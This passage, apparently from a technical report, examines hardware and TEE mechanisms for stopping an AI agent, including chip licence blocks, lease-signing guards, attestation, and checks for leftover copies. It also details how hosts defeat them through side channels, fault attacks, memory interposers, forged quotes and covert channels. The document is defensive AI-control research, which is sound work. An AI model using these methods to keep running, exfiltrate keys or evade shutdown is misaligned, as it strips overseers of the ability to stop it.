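This estimate assumes that the blocks are about as densely packed as the rest of the chip. It also leaves out the engineering work needed to fit the blocks into a chip without slowing important operations. A faulty block could also disable a chip whose owner has a valid licence.

### What the blocks can resist

The main adversary in Petrie's threat model is a secret, non-state project with a budget of about $1 billion and expertise in hardware. A more ambitious version includes a government that has the chips and openly tries to unlock them. In both cases, the goal is to prevent unauthorised use of at least 10,000 chips, but someone protecting a single agent might need only eight.

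An attacker might make a block skip its licence check by disturbing the chip's voltage, shining a laser at it, or editing its circuits with a focused ion beam. Each method might work on one block, but the attacker would have to repeat it on thousands without damaging the chip. Petrie notes that the most common ion-beam tools are too imprecise for the small circuits in advanced AI chips. Placing the licence check next to the operation it controls makes an edit more likely to break both.

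Thousands of blocks protect much less against a flaw they all share. If a bug in the signature check lets an attacker forge licences, the same forgery may work on every block. An attacker who steals the authority's private key can also create unlimited licences. An owner might instead find calculations that avoid the blocks, so auditors would have to check that every important path through the chip contains several of them.

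Petrie therefore suggests using several types of block on the same chip. One type needs no cryptography. The manufacturer stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives the authority a copy. Each nonce selects 50 of these bits, and a valid licence must contain them. After about 100 licences over five years, an attacker might know half the bits. Petrie estimates that guessing the unknown bits in a licence would take about 2²⁵ attempts, or a year at one attempt per second.

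That estimate may be too optimistic if the attacker can request a new nonce before every guess. For each selected bit, the attacker has a one-half chance of knowing it and otherwise a one-half chance of guessing it correctly. The chance of getting all 50 right is

(3/4)⁵⁰ ≈ 1 in 1.8 million

With a one-second delay for the nonce and another for checking the licence, an attack would take about 41 days on average to succeed. It would open only one block for one licence period, and the attacker would need to repeat it for the others. This weakens the case for relying on this type of block alone, but Petrie proposes it as an addition to the cryptographic blocks.

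The blocks also have to send their nonces out of the data centre. Petrie estimates the total at about 10 kilobytes and acknowledges that owners of isolated sites may worry about leaks. For 10,000 blocks with 128-bit nonces, the total would be 160 kilobytes. A malicious chip could hide a good deal of secret data in messages that are supposed to look random.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes other proposed ways to disable a chip. Tamper detectors would blow microscopic fuses and permanently disable a chip if someone opened it, and "region locking" would disable a chip that could not verify its location. The survey calls Petrie's design the most detailed one for a hardware kill switch but describes enforcement built into chips as "largely theoretical". *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, published three months later, still describes most enforcement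 mechanisms as policy proposals. Forzani's simulated circuit is closer to an implementation, but it tests a different kind of switch.

### Stopping a chip or stopping an agent

Even a perfect chip licence would be an imprecise way to stop an agent. An agent's control program usually runs on an ordinary processor, and the GPUs that run its model may serve thousands of other people. Withholding those GPUs' licences would interrupt everyone using them, but the maintenance agent could send its requests to the same model on licensed GPUs at another data centre. Its scripts could also keep running without a model.

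Chip licences are better suited to preventing a company from training a large model, because the authority then needs to stop thousands of chips, whichever program each one is running. The licences could also help against an agent that runs its own model on a known group of GPUs, as long as the authority can wait for the allowances to run out.

Petrie suggests that future licences could permit only particular model weights or approved workloads. This would let an authority ban one model without disabling the chips for everything else. But two agents can use identical weights, with one repairing software and the other attacking it. To stop only the attacker, the authority would still need to control something only that agent uses, such as its signing key or network connection.

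## Side channels and faults caused by software

Withholding a signing key stops an agent only if nobody else has a copy, but a host can sometimes get one even while the processor's isolation is on. It may use a side channel, which leaks secrets through timing, power use, memory access patterns or other effects of computation. It may also induce a fault, an error in the enclave's execution that makes the guard skip a check or leak its key. Many of these attacks need only software, so an operator with administrative access can carry them out without opening the server.

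How badly an attack damages the authority's control depends on what the host gets from it.

| What the host gets | What it can then do | What the authority can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The key to the model's weights | Run the model anywhere, even after a shutdown | Protect future models with a new key |
| The guard's signing key | Sign for the agent after the lease expires | Tell services to reject the matching public key |
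| The chip's attestation key | Pass off ordinary software as a stoppable enclave | Reject that chip's quotes and replace every key it received |
| A fault at the right moment | Make the guard sign without a valid lease | Have services check for current permission themselves |
| The public key for checking approvals | Nothing new | No action needed |

The host usually already has the encrypted weights on its disks, so if the 32-byte key leaks, the host can decrypt the whole model, and the authority cannot take that copy back. The public key in the last row can only verify approvals, not create them.

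### Reading secrets from outside

Programs on the same chip often share a cache. An attacker can work out which parts of the cache another program has just used by timing its own reads, as CloneBuster does to find clones. If the guard's signing code uses bits of the key to choose which table entries to read, the timings reveal some of those bits. Developers prevent this with constant-time code, which executes the same instructions and reads the same addresses whatever the key is.

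Speculative execution can leak secrets from code that looks safe. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions will come next and starts running them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but the discarded work may have changed the cache in ways an attacker can detect. Three of the five flaws that Swidowski and colleagues found in Intel's TDX module involved speculative execution. They exposed the module's own confidential memory, and the reviewers rated each 4.1 out of 10 for severity.

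Encrypted memory can also reveal something about its contents. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain that AMD's memory encryption is deterministic:

ciphertext = Encrypt(memory key, address, value)

The same value at the same address always encrypts to the same ciphertext, so a host that can read the ciphertext can tell when a value changes and when an earlier one returns. If the guard's signing code repeatedly writes one of two values to the same place, depending on a bit of the key, the host can tell the two apart without decrypting either. Ordinary constant-time code doesn't prevent this, because the address stays the same and only the value changes. AMD's recent processors offer Ciphertext Hiding, which stops the host from reading the ciphertext.

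The host can also use the processor's performance counters, which record events such as completed instructions. It can interrupt a protected virtual machine after almost every instruction and read the counters each time to help work out what the software is doing. Power measurements have leaked cryptographic secrets in a similar way. According to Shen and Qin, AMD has since introduced separate counters for virtual machines.

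Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues point out in *StackWarp* that cache and ciphertext attacks affect only confidentiality and that software in the virtual machine can defend against them. That is less reassuring for a guard than for most programs, because a guard's main job is to keep a key confidential.

There is less research on GPUs. NVIDIA's GH200 combines a processor with a GPU and can move pages of memory between them. *PAGE404* (2026) reports that delays from these moves let one customer spy on another, even though each had a separate partition of the GPU. The spy could identify types of AI and other GPU workloads with about 90 percent accuracy or better, and estimate the length of the text a language model had processed to within 4.6 tokens on average. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

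The researchers also built a covert channel, a leak the sender creates deliberately. It carried 8,100 bits per second with a 4 percent error rate. An agent with no network access could use such a channel to send a 256-bit key to an accomplice in about 0.03 seconds, plus time for correcting errors. Sending the 229-gigabyte model from the earlier examples would take about seven years. A channel this slow therefore threatens keys and passwords but hardly threatens weights, unless it leaks the key that decrypts them.

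GPU partitioning and confidential mode are different features, so these figures do not show how much a confidential GPU would leak. Forough and colleagues list side channels during text generation among the open problems for protecting agents.

### Making the guard skip a check

A fault attack changes what the enclave does. If software lowers the processor's voltage too far, calculations can come out wrong. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads one part of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring parts flip. Other attacks give the enclave outdated data. CacheWarp, for example, let a malicious hypervisor discard recent changes to a protected virtual machine's memory, so the machine kept using old values. If that machine ran a guard, the attack could erase the guard's record of a stop order. AMD has fixed the flaw.

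Zhang and colleagues' StackWarp attack affects AMD processors from the first Zen generation to Zen 5. Programs keep temporary values and return addresses in an area of memory called the stack, and a register called the stack pointer tracks their position in it. These processors can run two threads on each core, but they did not properly separate a setting that the threads share. A hypervisor on one thread could therefore change the stack pointer of a protected virtual machine on the other. The attacker needed control of the hypervisor but initially could not read the virtual machine's memory or run code in it.

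Zhang and colleagues used this in four attacks:

- They recovered a 2,048-bit RSA signing key from a single faulty signature. Each attempt took less than a tenth of a second, and repeated attempts always succeeded in the end.
- They logged in to a server without the password in 7 of 10 attempts, each within eight seconds.
- An ordinary user became an administrator in 16 of 20 attempts.
- They took control of the operating system's kernel in 10 of 10 attempts.

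The third attack is the most like skipping a lease check. The Linux program sudo gets the ID of the user running it from the kernel, and the attack changed that ID to the administrator's. A guard similarly compares its clock with the expiry time and acts on the result. If a host can change that result, the guard will sign with an expired lease even though its code, measurement and clock are all correct.

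The first attack is worse because the host no longer needs the guard. RSA software often calculates a signature in two halves to save time. If only one half is wrong, anyone who sees the signature can work out the private key. The guard can check each signature before releasing it, but a host that can cause one fault may be able to cause a second that skips the check.

Constant-time code does not help against StackWarp. AMD processors also have a shadow stack, which keeps a protected copy of return addresses and halts a program that tries to return to the wrong place. The shadow stack would block the kernel attack but not the change to the user number. Zhang and colleagues recommended turning off the second thread on each core until AMD's update was in place. They ran the same search on an Intel processor with TDX and found no equivalent flaw.

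The authority can also design the lease so that a skipped check gains the host very little. Each approval could include a certificate for the guard's public key that expires after 60 seconds, and the code repository would accept a change only with a current certificate. Once the certificate expired, the repository would reject signatures from a guard that skipped its own check or a host that had stolen the signing key. This works only with services that support these certificates and have a reliable clock.

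A host can also exploit the order in which a TDX module carries out operations. The most serious flaw that Swidowski and colleagues found let a malicious host interrupt a virtual machine's transfer from another server and switch the machine to debug mode before the transfer finished. The host could then read everything in the machine, including any keys. Before the move, the authority might have checked a valid quote showing that debug mode was off and released its keys. The flaw affected only virtual machines that allowed migration, so the reviewers advised customers to confirm in the attestation report that migration was off until Intel's fix was fully in place.

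### When the attestation key is stolen

A host that has a chip's attestation key can sign a quote containing any measurement. It could claim to be running the approved guard while running ordinary software. The authority would register that software's public key, and the software would request leases and keep signing after they expired. If the authority ordered it to erase its key, it would send a convincing but false quote as proof of erasure. A key broker would also send it the key to the model's weights.

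In 2018, Van Bulck and colleagues presented Foreshadow, an attack that used speculative execution to read data from Intel SGX enclaves. They extracted the attestation key from one of these, the quoting enclave. Intel released updates and replaced the keys. Two years later, van Schaik and colleagues used an attack called SGAxe to extract attestation keys again, from machines with all the updates then available. SGX quotes at the time could hide which machine had signed them, so one stolen key could cast doubt on quotes from many machines.

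AMD's separate attestation key for each firmware version limits the damage. In simplified form, the chip stores a root secret, S(255), and calculates a secret for each lower version number from the one above it:

S(v − 1) = Hash(S(v))

Firmware version 20 receives S(20). It can calculate S(19) from it, but nobody can reverse the hash to get S(21) and sign as a newer version.

Shen and Qin broke this protection on EPYC Milan, the first AMD processors to support SEV-SNP. They needed administrator control of the server and the ability to replace the firmware stored on its motherboard, which operators can often do remotely. A flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 let them run their own code on the chip's security processor. They could then recover the root secret because AMD had blocked software from reading the fuses that hold it, but not from writing to them. With that secret, a host can sign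 a valid report for any firmware version.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes the first step as a "legacy attack" that updates have prevented since 2021. When Shen and Qin reported the second step, AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need for action, because the attack depended on the first. But a hostile host can install the old firmware, steal the root secret, and sign a report that gives the latest version number. Checking for a minimum version will not detect this. AMD's response may satisfy a customer who trusts the provider to keep its firmware current, but an authority that expects the host to resist should refuse quotes from Milan processors, even if they appear up to date. Shen and Qin did not test later generations.

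Researchers at ETH Zurich found another way to forge AMD's reports. Their attack, Fabricked, changes how the chip routes memory traffic during startup. According to Tom's Hardware, it needs only software, works every time, and gives a malicious host full access to a protected virtual machine's memory. The verifier can respond to this attack by requiring updated firmware. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists fixes for four series of EPYC processors and the minimum version to require for each.

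Requiring a minimum firmware version helps only if the processor reports its version accurately. GCVE's *CVE-2025-52536* (2026), an entry in a public database of security flaws, describes a fault in AMD's firmware that could let a privileged attacker roll it back to an older version. The entry records no known exploitation.

Moving the signing key to a separate security chip avoids some of these attacks, but such chips have flaws too. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* describes a flaw that could let a local attacker with high privileges falsify a TPM's attestation keys.

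### From discovery to enforcement

When somebody discovers a flaw, the chipmaker has to write a fix, operators have to install it, and verifiers have to start rejecting machines without it. Until verifiers do that, a hostile host can keep the flaw by skipping the update.

| Flaw | Reported or found | First fixes | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcode signatures (AMD) | 25 September 2024 | 17 December 2024 | 3 February 2025 |
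| StackWarp (AMD) | 24 March 2025 | Mid-2025 | 15 January 2026 |
| Migration to debug mode (Intel) | April to September 2025 | September to December 2025 | 10 February 2026 |
| Fabricked (AMD) | By November 2025 | 26 November 2025 | April 2026 |

The first row concerns a flaw that let an administrator load malicious microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. According to the dates in Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability affecting Zen 1 to Zen 4* (2025), the fix came 83 days after the report, and disclosure followed 48 days later. Delaying disclosure after a fix gives operators time to install the update before attackers learn about the flaw, but this only helps if operators want to install it.

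AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* shows that the fix for StackWarp arrived in stages. For Genoa, one of the affected processor generations, the microcode was available on its own on 14 July 2025, and server makers received the full firmware package in December.

During this interval, the lease calculation no longer holds. The authority may expect an agent to stop signing within 61 seconds of its decision, but a host with a working attack on the guard can keep the agent signing until somebody fixes the flaw.

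To close it, the verifier has to raise its minimum versions. For the microcode flaw, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* gives an example of what to require on one type of machine:

- bootloader version 4 or later
- SEV-SNP firmware version 24 or later
- microcode version 219 or later

Google also says that it has already updated its servers and that customers don't need to do anything. An authority that distrusts the host needs the evidence from the quote, not Google's assurance. AMD confirms that a protected virtual machine can check for the microcode fix in its attestation report, although some servers need new firmware and a restart before the report shows it.

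Intel's TCB recovery process makes outdated components show up as less secure when a verifier checks them. For the flaws that Swidowski and colleagues found, Intel planned to start the process only after the public disclosure in February 2026, although some machines had received the fix five months earlier.

A lease can make the new policy take effect quickly. If the guard has to send a fresh quote with every renewal, the authority can raise the minimum version and every outdated guard will lose permission within about a minute. If the authority checks quotes only when a guard starts, an old guard could run for months. But a sudden change also stops agents whose honest operators have not finished updating. The authority could set a deadline of a few days for most agents and a much shorter one for those that can do serious harm. It should also record each guard's firmware version so that it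 knows how many agents the change would stop.

The keys need replacing after the update, because it prevents new leaks but does not protect a key that has already leaked. The updated guard should generate a new signing key, and the repository should then reject the old one. If a host might have stolen an attestation key, the authority also has to replace every secret the broker released to that chip. Encrypting a model's weights with a new key helps only if the host has not already decrypted a copy.

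Some precautions reduce the risk from flaws that nobody has reported. Keeping other customers off the guard's server removes attackers who share its cache, but it doesn't protect against the host. Turning off the second thread on each core removes another shared resource. AMD has a setting that keeps the second thread idle while a protected virtual machine runs, and the attestation report shows whether the setting is on. Zhang and colleagues could not test whether it would block StackWarp because the standard Linux hypervisor did not yet support the setting when they wrote their paper.

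The guard also needs good random numbers for its nonces and keys. In October 2025, Google Cloud warned that two versions of a random-number instruction on AMD's Zen 5 processors could fail without reporting an error. Linux uses a third version that works correctly, so a guard that gets its random numbers from Linux avoids the problem.

### Scrutiny or failure

Gloria Z imagines someone who thinks TEEs would be valuable for AI governance but, unsure how to argue for them and afraid of seeming naive about security, just repeats that "SGX is broken; you can't trust Intel". The usual reply is that researchers find flaws because they look for them, and that a product with no published flaws may have had no reviewers. Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* makes this case for its five-month review with Google, arguing that a product becomes stronger as more people examine it.

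The record partly supports Intel. Intel published an earlier joint review of TDX 1.5, in which it and Microsoft's researchers examined 29 possible attacks and confirmed six vulnerabilities, which Intel could then fix. Three of them broke the basic promise to keep a virtual machine's data secret and unaltered. But Google's team later found five more in the same major version, and in August 2026 Google Cloud announced another set of TDX flaws that could let a host bypass attestation checks or decrypt protected memory. Each review leads to some fixes, but there is little sign yet that reviewers are running out of flaws to find.

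Counting flaws is also a poor way to compare manufacturers. Intel (2026) advertises that AMD reported 77 percent more vulnerabilities than Intel in its confidential-computing firmware between 2023 and 2025. By Intel's own argument about scrutiny, some of that difference could exist because more people examined AMD's firmware or because AMD disclosed more. It would be more useful to compare how long each company's flaws remained exploitable on machines that still passed attestation.

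*Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) argues that forging an attestation takes cutting-edge expertise in hardware security, so known flaws should not prevent academics from using TEEs as evidence of honest research. The argument is plausible when the potential forger is a scientist tempted to invent a result, but a data-centre operator protecting a profitable agent could hire the experts. The operator might not even need them, since Shen and Qin have published code for their complete attack.

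The argument from scrutiny is more convincing for signing keys than for model weights. If a signing key leaks, the authority can fix the flaw, replace the key, and regain control of what the agent signs. But if the key to the weights leaks even once before the fix, the host can keep running the model without ever passing attestation again.

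## Physical access and trust in the hardware maker

Someone who opens a server can attach a device to the wires between the processor and its memory chips. Chipmakers can usually fix a software flaw with an update, but an update cannot protect these wires.

A host with only administrative access must reach memory through the processor, which blocks requests for an enclave's private data. Recent AMD processors can also hide the ciphertext from the host. An interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its socket, avoids both restrictions because data pass through it between the processor and memory. A passive interposer copies the signals, and an active one can also change them.

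### Encryption without freshness

An interposer captures only ciphertext, but current Intel and AMD servers encrypt memory deterministically, so ciphertexts repeat. An attacker who works out what some of them stand for can recognise them whenever they reappear.

Signing software is a good target because it handles a small set of known values in an order that depends on a secret. In ECDSA, a common signature method, the signer chooses a secret number k for each signature and calculates

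s = (h + r·d) / k (mod n)

where h is the document's hash, d is the private key, n is a public constant, and r and s form the signature. Anyone with the document and the signature knows everything except k and d. If the memory traffic reveals k, the attacker can calculate

d = (s·k − h) / r (mod n)

A single observed signature can therefore give away the guard's private key.

An active interposer can also replay old data. Suppose the guard allows 15 payments a day and keeps the running total in memory. After the fifteenth payment, the attacker supplies the ciphertext from when the total was three. It decrypts correctly, and the guard approves 12 more payments. If the guard checks its monotonic counter only when it restarts, it will not detect the replay, because it has not restarted.

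Freshness protection prevents this by including a version number that changes with every write:

ciphertext = Encrypt(memory key, address, version, value)

The processor also stores a code that reveals tampering, and protects the version numbers so that an attacker can't restore old data. The original SGX for personal computers had this protection. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the server version dropped it to increase encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. A large AI model needs the extra memory but a guard doesn't, so the change was a bad one for someone who wants to stop an agent.

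### From BadRAM to TEE.fail

In 2020, *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues, showed that an attacker could learn an enclave's secrets from the unencrypted addresses on the memory bus alone. The equipment reportedly cost about $170,000, so such attacks seemed unlikely outside a laboratory.

BadRAM, an attack that researchers disclosed in December 2024, needed about $10 of equipment, according to The Record's *BadRAM*. A memory module reports its size to the computer at start-up. BadRAM made the module report a false size, so that two addresses led to the same physical memory and a host could reach protected data through the second address. AMD released firmware that checks for this at start-up. *Rogue Memory*, the researchers' page, notes that Intel already had such a check for TDX and the server version of SGX, and that the older SGX's integrity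 and freshness protection almost entirely prevents the attack. *When Memory Lies* (Wilke, 2025), however, lists leaked write patterns as a remaining problem for the older SGX.

Three more attacks followed in September and October 2025:

| Attack | Memory | Platforms | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon | Under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key |
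| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Access to SGX memory, the platform's SGX key, and forged AMD reports |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

The WireTap attack used a passive interposer to build a dictionary of ciphertexts. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the attack took less than 45 minutes. The researchers then used a forged quote to join a blockchain's test network, which sent them its shared secret.

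Battering RAM defeats the checks that stopped BadRAM. Its interposer behaves normally while the computer starts, then redirects memory addresses (The Hacker News, 2025). De Meulemeester, Van Bulck and Oswald (2026) report that the attack let them read and write SGX memory at will and plant lasting backdoors in AMD's protected virtual machines. With that access, a host could disable a guard's stop routine after launch, and the measurement would still match.

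TEE.fail extended the passive attack to DDR5, the newer memory that TDX servers use. Chuang and colleagues extracted the platform's certified key from an Intel machine with the best possible security status, "UpToDate", and could then sign attestation quotes for software with no TEE protection. The Ritual developer puts the attack time at about 15 minutes, while a news report quoted by Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, gives three. The attacker also has to control the server's operating system, which would hinder a thief but not the server's operator, who already has that control.

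In a separate test that did not involve Intel's attestation keys, Chuang and colleagues extracted an application's private key from its enclave, so protecting the attestation keys would not have been enough. They also recovered signing keys from constant-time code on AMD's Zen 5, which offers Ciphertext Hiding, because that feature hides ciphertext from software but not from a device attached to the memory bus. A host could extract a guard's signing key in the same way, without forging any attestation quotes.

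The attack also affected NVIDIA's GPU attestation, without the researchers having to extract a key from a GPU. They presented forged TDX evidence together with a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer, and passed NVIDIA's checks while running their workloads unprotected. A GPU's report can show that a genuine GPU is in confidential mode somewhere, but the verifier relies on the processor's quote to connect that GPU to a particular virtual machine.

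### Why the makers don't plan a fix

Intel and AMD regard all three attacks of 2025 as outside what they promised to prevent. Intel says its memory encryption offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities", and traces this limit to a paper it published in 2021. It did not plan to give WireTap or Battering RAM an entry in the public database of security flaws. Intel did not change its position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD likewise says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP".

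The makers disclosed these limits before the attacks. Chuang and colleagues object to how people use the products. Server TEEs rely on the data centre's operator for physical security, but many customers use them because they do not want to trust the operator. An authority that uses a TEE to stop an agent against the operator's wishes would make the same mistake.

Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors have an optional mode that checks memory integrity, which Intel recommends as a defense against attacks that redirect addresses, such as Battering RAM. The mode would not hide repeated ciphertexts from a passive interposer, and Intel lists both generations as affected by TEE.fail. Intel has also indicated that it cannot fix the encryption on current processors with microcode. Writing in 2026, Chuang and colleagues expect these attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

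AMD has sometimes fixed physical attacks despite its policy of treating them as out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, published in August 2026, describes an attack that could run an intruder's code on the processor's security chip. AMD called the attack out of scope but had already released firmware fixes for four series of its EPYC server processors in November and December 2025. On the 7003 series, the update did not change the bootloader's version number, so a verifier that checks only that number cannot tell whether a machine has the fix. AMD lists a separate platform information bit that shows this.

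### Three buildings

In the first case, an AI laboratory runs the maintenance agent in its own guarded data centre and wants to be able to stop it. The agent may take over the server's software, but it cannot physically attach a device to the server's memory. The Ritual developer describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres. An intruder would have to bring in an interposer, install it on a live server and retrieve the data, and several people would probably know. The laboratory can therefore rely on its leases and erasure quotes to the extent that the software is sound. The main physical risk is an employee who helps the agent.

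Strong physical security at the data centre may not help a regulator who wants to stop the laboratory's agent, because the guards work for the laboratory, and the laboratory may be the regulator's adversary.

A cloud provider usually has little interest in keeping one customer's agent running, and it could lose a lot of business if customers caught it attacking their machines. Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware transparency at Google before moving to Apple, thinks it is a mistake to try to remove the host from the trust boundary altogether. The Ritual developer quotes her as saying that confidential computing is meant to make it too expensive to force a provider to disclose customers' data. On that view, the TEE protects the guard from a dishonest technician, but the authority still has to trust the company.

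A government may force the company to cooperate. US national security letters demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer, and the government issued more than 11,000 in 2023. The Ritual developer worries that similar secret demands could make a provider capture data around an enclave. Someone who asks a provider to shut down an agent must also worry that a government might keep a copy of the agent's files.

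In an adversary's building, the host controls the software and the hardware and has as much time as it needs. The authority should assume the host can extract every key released to that building.

| Claim | Laboratory stopping its own agent | Rented cloud with a neutral provider | Adversary's building |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's signatures stop when the lease expires | Holds, apart from software flaws and insiders | Holds if nobody has attacked the machine physically | Fails, because the host may have the signing key |
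| A quote shows that the guard erased its key | Holds on the same conditions | Holds if the machine is really at the provider | Fails, because the host can forge the quote |
| The model cannot start again without the broker | Holds if no other copy of the key exists | Holds on the same condition | Holds only if the broker never released the key there |
| The process has halted | Staff can cut the power and check | The provider can end the virtual machine and report it | Needs inspectors, or outside control of the power |
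| Outside services reject the agent | Holds if the services check current permission | Holds on the same condition | Holds on the same condition |

The guarantee in the last row holds in every case because the check runs on someone else's computer, such as a code repository server that requires a current certificate from the authority.

The authority can also keep the signing key at another site, on a server it controls. A guard there could receive requests over the network and return signatures, so an interposer on the agent's server could not capture the key. This makes the agent slower and dependent on the connection, but it is safer than sending the key to an adversary. A separate security module also keeps the key off the memory wires, provided that the module itself enforces the lease.

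### Proving where a machine is

A quote shows that a processor is genuine, but not whether it is in a cloud provider's data centre or an attacker's home. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, and the Ritual developer explains that anyone could run it at home and produce a TDX quote that looks like one from Google. According to the survey, Microsoft and Amazon sign evidence that a machine is theirs, and Google was reportedly working on something similar.

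Intel's proposal for closing this gap is the Platform Ownership Endorsement, a signed statement of who owns a machine. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, an internet standards draft from July, describe the format. It works roughly as follows:

1. The machine's owner, or someone acting for the owner, signs a statement that links the platform's identity number to the owner's name. The statement has a start date and an end date.
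2. The verifier receives a quote from the machine and obtains the statement separately.
3. The verifier compares the full identity number in the statement with the one in the quote, and checks the signature and dates.
4. If everything matches, the verifier reports the owner's name, and the authority decides whether to trust that owner.

A signed statement of who owns a server would stop someone from posing as a cloud provider with a key extracted from a privately bought server, because the provider never endorsed that server. It would not stop an employee who attacks one of the provider's own machines. The verifier also has to know independently which signers to trust, and the statement doesn't show where the machine is or whether anyone has opened it.

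The draft has no way to revoke an individual statement, so each one stays valid until it expires. Intel's software sets a default lifetime of five years. If a company sold a server after one year, the old statement could still be used to vouch for it for another four. A factory reset gives the platform a new identity number, which makes the old statement useless, but the seller has to perform the reset. An authority should ask for much shorter lifetimes.

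*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* also describes Proof of Cloud. At its first level, the only one operating, people confirm that particular hardware is under a provider's control, but checking processors one by one is slow. *Mind the Gap* presents a related protocol that combines evidence from the chipmaker and the data centre's operator. The simplest method is a list of approved processors in buildings the authority has inspected. Chuang and colleagues say some blockchain projects are already adopting this method.

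The authority could also time a machine's replies. A signal travels at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a machine that answers within t milliseconds can be no farther away than

150 × t kilometres

Timing a fresh quote can't show that the guard is nearby, because the quote takes too long to produce. Jin and colleagues' Nitro Enclave took about 98 milliseconds to generate one, long enough for a signal to reach a computer 14,700 kilometres away and return. A guard could answer a simpler challenge much faster, but even a one-millisecond reply could come from up to 150 kilometres away. A host that has extracted the guard's key can also copy it to a computer near the authority and have that computer answer.

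A tamper-evident enclosure, such as a sealed cage, shows whether someone has opened the server. Unlike a module that erases its keys when opened, a seal helps only when somebody inspects it. If inspectors visit every 30 days, a host that breaks the seal and steals the key just after a visit has almost a month to use it. A sensor inside the enclosure could report every few seconds that the seal is intact, and the authority could renew the lease only while those reports arrive. The sensor would need its own key that the host cannot extract.

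### Vouching for a chip that does not exist

These checks all assume that the maker certifies only genuine chips. Someone who controls the maker's certifying key can create a key pair on an ordinary laptop and sign a certificate attributing it to a new processor with current firmware. Any quote they sign with the new private key will pass the verifier's checks, even though no such processor exists. If the authority accepts only processors on a list of inspected ones, the forger can issue a second certificate for one of those.

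Gloria Z, a Ritual developer, considers the origin of these keys the hardest part of TEE hardware to accept. The keys include the maker's certifying keys and the secret in each chip. Gloria Z suspects that Intel and AMD keep the secrets of every processor they ship, and that a government could order them to disclose some, but describes this as speculative. If a maker destroyed its copies of the chip secrets, nobody could later steal them to impersonate existing chips, but anyone with the certifying key could still make fake chips appear genuine.

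A chipmaker has strong commercial reasons not to do this for an ordinary customer. The assumption that it won't is much weaker between governments. If a US company promises to stop an agent and China wants proof, attestation quotes from Intel, AMD or NVIDIA all depend on companies under US jurisdiction. Gloria Z argues that an international treaty probably could not rely only on makers from one country.

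Even an honest maker's chips are hard to inspect because the circuits are tiny and the designs are secret, so a buyer cannot easily tell whether a factory added something. An auditor with access to the factory can check more, but everyone else then has to trust the auditor.

OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for the part of a chip that checks its firmware and protects its identity. Outsiders can examine these designs for mistakes and hidden functions. Gloria Z notes that some open designs are already in commercial products, including Chromebooks, but that manufacturing remains opaque. Outsiders therefore cannot use an open design to prove that a finished chip matches it. Neither design would have prevented TEE.fail, because the weakness is in how the main processor encrypts its memory.

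Researchers are also working on keys that no maker has to store. A physically unclonable function derives a key from tiny random differences between chips, and probing the circuit tends to destroy those differences. Somebody still has to record which key belongs to which chip when it leaves the factory, but nobody keeps a list of secret keys that could be stolen. The Ritual developer describes the Trustless TEE Initiative, a project that combines this idea with open designs and a way to inspect finished chips without damaging them. Developing the signing chip alone is a four-year programme.

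For now, an authority can reduce its dependence on one maker by using two guards, for example one on an Intel processor and one on an AMD processor, with separate keys. The code repository accepts a change only if both have signed it. Suppose an adversary has a 10 percent chance of obtaining each key, and the two chances are independent. The chance of obtaining both is

0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent

If the two guards instead share one key as a backup for each other, stealing it from either is enough, and the chance rises to

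1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19 percent

If both guards are in the same building, the chances of each being compromised are not independent, because the TEE.fail attack worked on both Intel and AMD processors. The guards should therefore have different hosts as well as different makers, preferably in different countries. Either guard can stop the agent's signatures by not signing, but a fault in either will also stop them.

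## Confirming that no copy or delegated task still runs

Suppose the maintenance agent's lease has expired, its guard has reported in an attestation quote that it erased the signing key, and the cloud provider has destroyed the virtual machine. These steps concern only one enclave, and six other things could still act for the agent.

| What could still act | Evidence that would reveal it | Control that ends it |
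|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights on unprotected hardware | Records of large transfers, unexplained power use, logins with the agent's credentials | Shutting down the machine, while revoked credentials limit the harm |
| A second enclave | A request for a lease or key from an unfamiliar public key, or the host's list of virtual machines | Expiry of its lease, then the host or a power cut |
| A sub-agent | The guard's record of what it delegated, or the logs of the sub-agent's operator | Revoking the delegated credentials, or its operator |
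| A scheduled job | Job lists on every machine the agent could reach, or logins at regular times | Deleting the job and revoking its token |
| A transaction already sent | Differences between the guard's signature log and the recipient's records | Cancellation or reversal by the recipient |
| A remote model called by another control program | The model provider's account and usage records | Closing the account and stopping the control program |

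People other than the stopping authority hold most of this evidence, and a hostile host can leave the second enclave off its list. The guard can help with transactions by numbering its signatures. If the final number in its last quote is 4,212 and the receiving services have only 4,209 of the signed documents, the host may be holding the other three. The services can then refuse those numbers.

### Why attestation cannot show absence

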